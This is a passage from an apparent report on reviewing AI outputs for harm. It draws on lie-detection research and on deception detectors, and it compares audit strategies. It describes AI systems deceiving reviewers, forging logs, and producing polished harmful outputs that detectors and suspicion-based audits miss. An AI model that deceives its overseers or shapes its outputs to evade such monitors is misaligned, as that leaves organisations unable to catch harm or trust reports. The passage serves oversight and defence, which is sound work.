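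In a stream of 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate would mean about 9 hits and 30 false alarms. But the nine reviewers would have to make 9,000 judgements, and the method also needs a set of outputs with known answers. The cells were also cancerous much more often than AI outputs are harmful. With only 1% of outputs harmful, the set with known answers might have to include many planted errors. The method cannot help if none of the nine reviewers sees any sign of harm.

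Bias in reviewers can also carry over to software trained on their decisions. Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no crowd's labels missed 24% of blasts, only slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves. Classifiers trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest in that feedback condition. An organisation that trains an AI reviewer on past human approvals could have the same problem.

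### Evidence in place of impressions

None of these remedies gives the reviewer new information about an output. In lie detection, the largest gains in accuracy have come from providing new information.

Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports that useful context, such as the basic facts of an alleged crime, raised lie-detection accuracy to as much as 75% in several experiments. In a 2001 study, students judged interviews with close to chance accuracy, but were 69% accurate when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

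It also helps to ask diagnostic questions, which honest and dishonest people tend to answer differently. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare report six studies in which small changes in the questions had large effects. With diagnostic questions, both students and experienced judges were right more than 70% of the time. Other questions pushed accuracy reliably below chance.

In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert interviewed 33 people and correctly judged whether each was being honest. The interviewees were students who had taken a difficult quiz for cash prizes (Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). The researchers then showed the recordings to 136 other students, who were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual judge. These students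 had asked no questions themselves, so they probably did better because of the information the expert had drawn out.

The perfect score rests on only 33 judgements, so it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. An accuracy of 79.1% is still too low when lies are rare. If that accuracy were the same for lies and truths, a reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful outputs in the stream and raise 207 false alarms.

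Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, turns these findings into advice. Interviewers should investigate before the interview, ignore the speaker's manner, ask questions whose answers they can check, and revise their judgement as evidence arrives. A reviewer of AI output has close equivalents:

- open the cited source and find the passage that supports the claim;
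- run tests that the AI system did not write, in an environment it cannot alter;
- recompute an important figure from the original data without looking at the system's working.

Asking an AI system "Are you sure this is correct?" is a poor check, because it is likely to give a confident yes whether or not the work is sound. Asking "Which file contains the test log?" is better, because the reviewer can open the file and compare it with the report. An adversarial system could forge a log it can write to, so the strongest evidence is a result the reviewer produces independently.

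Such checks address poor discrimination directly, but they take time, and they help only if their results would differ between sound and harmful work. The evidence that they work on AI output comes from AI reviewers. Lijo's reviewer corrected every error it looked up, and Fox and colleagues' AI judges caught more omissions when they checked notes fact by fact. The evidence for human reviewers is more mixed, since physicians sometimes accepted wrong answers that came with plausible citations, and people overseeing coding agents ran the wrong tests.

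### Paying more for rare finds

A reviewer who loses little by missing a harmful output has a reason to check and flag less, and rewards might correct this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search for three possible targets. The most common target appeared in 35% of displays and the rarest in 5%. Participants earned points towards a £25 lottery for correct answers given within a second.

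In one experiment, participants earned the most points for finding the rarest target, up to seven times as many as for the most common one. In another, participants earned the same for every target. People still missed the rarest target most often in both experiments, but the gap between rare and common targets was smaller when the rare one was worth more points. Each experiment had 36 participants and the comparison between the two was exploratory, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether rewards help at all.

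According to the formal models, a larger reward for catching faults should make a sensible reviewer flag outputs more readily and check them for longer. Reviewers might flag trivial faults to collect the reward, so payment should depend on a confirmed serious fault. If such faults turn up once a year, the reward may be too remote to affect daily work unless reviewers can also earn it by catching planted errors.

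### Sending suspicious outputs to careful reviewers

An organisation that can carefully review only a few AI outputs has to choose which ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests one way of choosing during the stage of training in which reviewers' preferences between pairs of answers shape how a model behaves. A detector uses the model's internal activity to score each answer for deception. Answers that score above a threshold go to an expensive, careful reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one.

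The experiment used simulated reviewers with fixed error rates. The cheap reviewer preferred a lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time when the detector had missed the lie. The careful reviewer preferred the lie only 12% of the time when the detector had flagged it. Because these rates were fixed, the experiment cannot show whether a reviewer becomes less careful as lies become rare.

After training with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion. Larger models ended up more honest, even though they were better at learning what the cheap reviewer liked. But 14% is still far too high for most uses.

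A version that rejected every flagged answer without human review did about as well, so the result is better evidence for the detector than for careful review.

False alarms depended heavily on the detector's training data. The table applies the rates in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* to a stream of 1,000 answers with 10 lies and a detector that catches 9 of them. Llama and Qwen are the model families tested.

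| Model and detector's training data | Honest answers flagged | Answers sent for careful review | Share of these that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same kind of data | 0.3% | 12 | 75% |
| Llama, different dataset | 3.7% | 46 | 20% |
| Llama, simple true and false facts | 14% | 148 | 6% |
| Qwen, different dataset | at least 43% | at least 435 | at most 2% |

In the first row, careful reviewers would find that three-quarters of their cases were lies, which should protect them against the low-prevalence effect and save time. The cheap reviewers would be more exposed to the effect, with one lie left among 988 answers and good reason to believe the detector had already dealt with the danger.

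The setting also made lies easier to detect, because every pair contained one lie and one truthful answer, and the conversation always included the information needed to recognise the lie.

### Random audits and suspicion

Auditing the outputs that look most suspicious works only if harmful outputs look suspicious, and an adversary will try to make sure they don't. Suppose the organisation can carefully audit 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and an audit catches 80% of the harmful outputs it covers. It can pick the 100 that a detector scores as most suspicious, pick 100 at random, or split the audits between the two methods. The table shows how many of the 10 harmful outputs each option would catch on average.

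| How the detector scores harmful outputs | 100 most suspicious | 100 at random | 70 most suspicious, 30 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more suspicious than sound ones (AUROC 0.95) | 6.7 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| The same as sound ones (0.50) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Less suspicious than sound ones (0.24) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

When the detector works, choosing outputs to review by suspicion is about eight times as effective as choosing them at random. It is no better than random when harmful outputs look ordinary, and much worse when they look better than ordinary. The last case can happen in practice, since each of EleutherAI's linear probes rated lies as more honest than truths on at least one new dataset. A human reviewer who selects outputs by their tone or neatness could similarly miss a polished deception.

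Random selection gives every output the same 10% chance of an audit, whatever it looks like. This is a weak defence against a single disaster, because random audits would catch it only 8% of the time. They work better against repeated harm. If a system produces 10 harmful outputs, random audits have about a 57% chance of catching at least one, which could prompt the organisation to recheck everything else the system has done.

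When the detector works, the mixed policy catches almost as many harmful outputs, 6.4 instead of 6.7. Its 30 random audits also test the detector, because finding a harmful output with a low score reveals a blind spot. This test is slow, because if the detector scored harmful outputs the same as sound ones, the random audits would find one about every 4,000 outputs. An organisation that cannot wait that long could plant disguised harmful outputs and count how many the detector ranks among the most suspicious.
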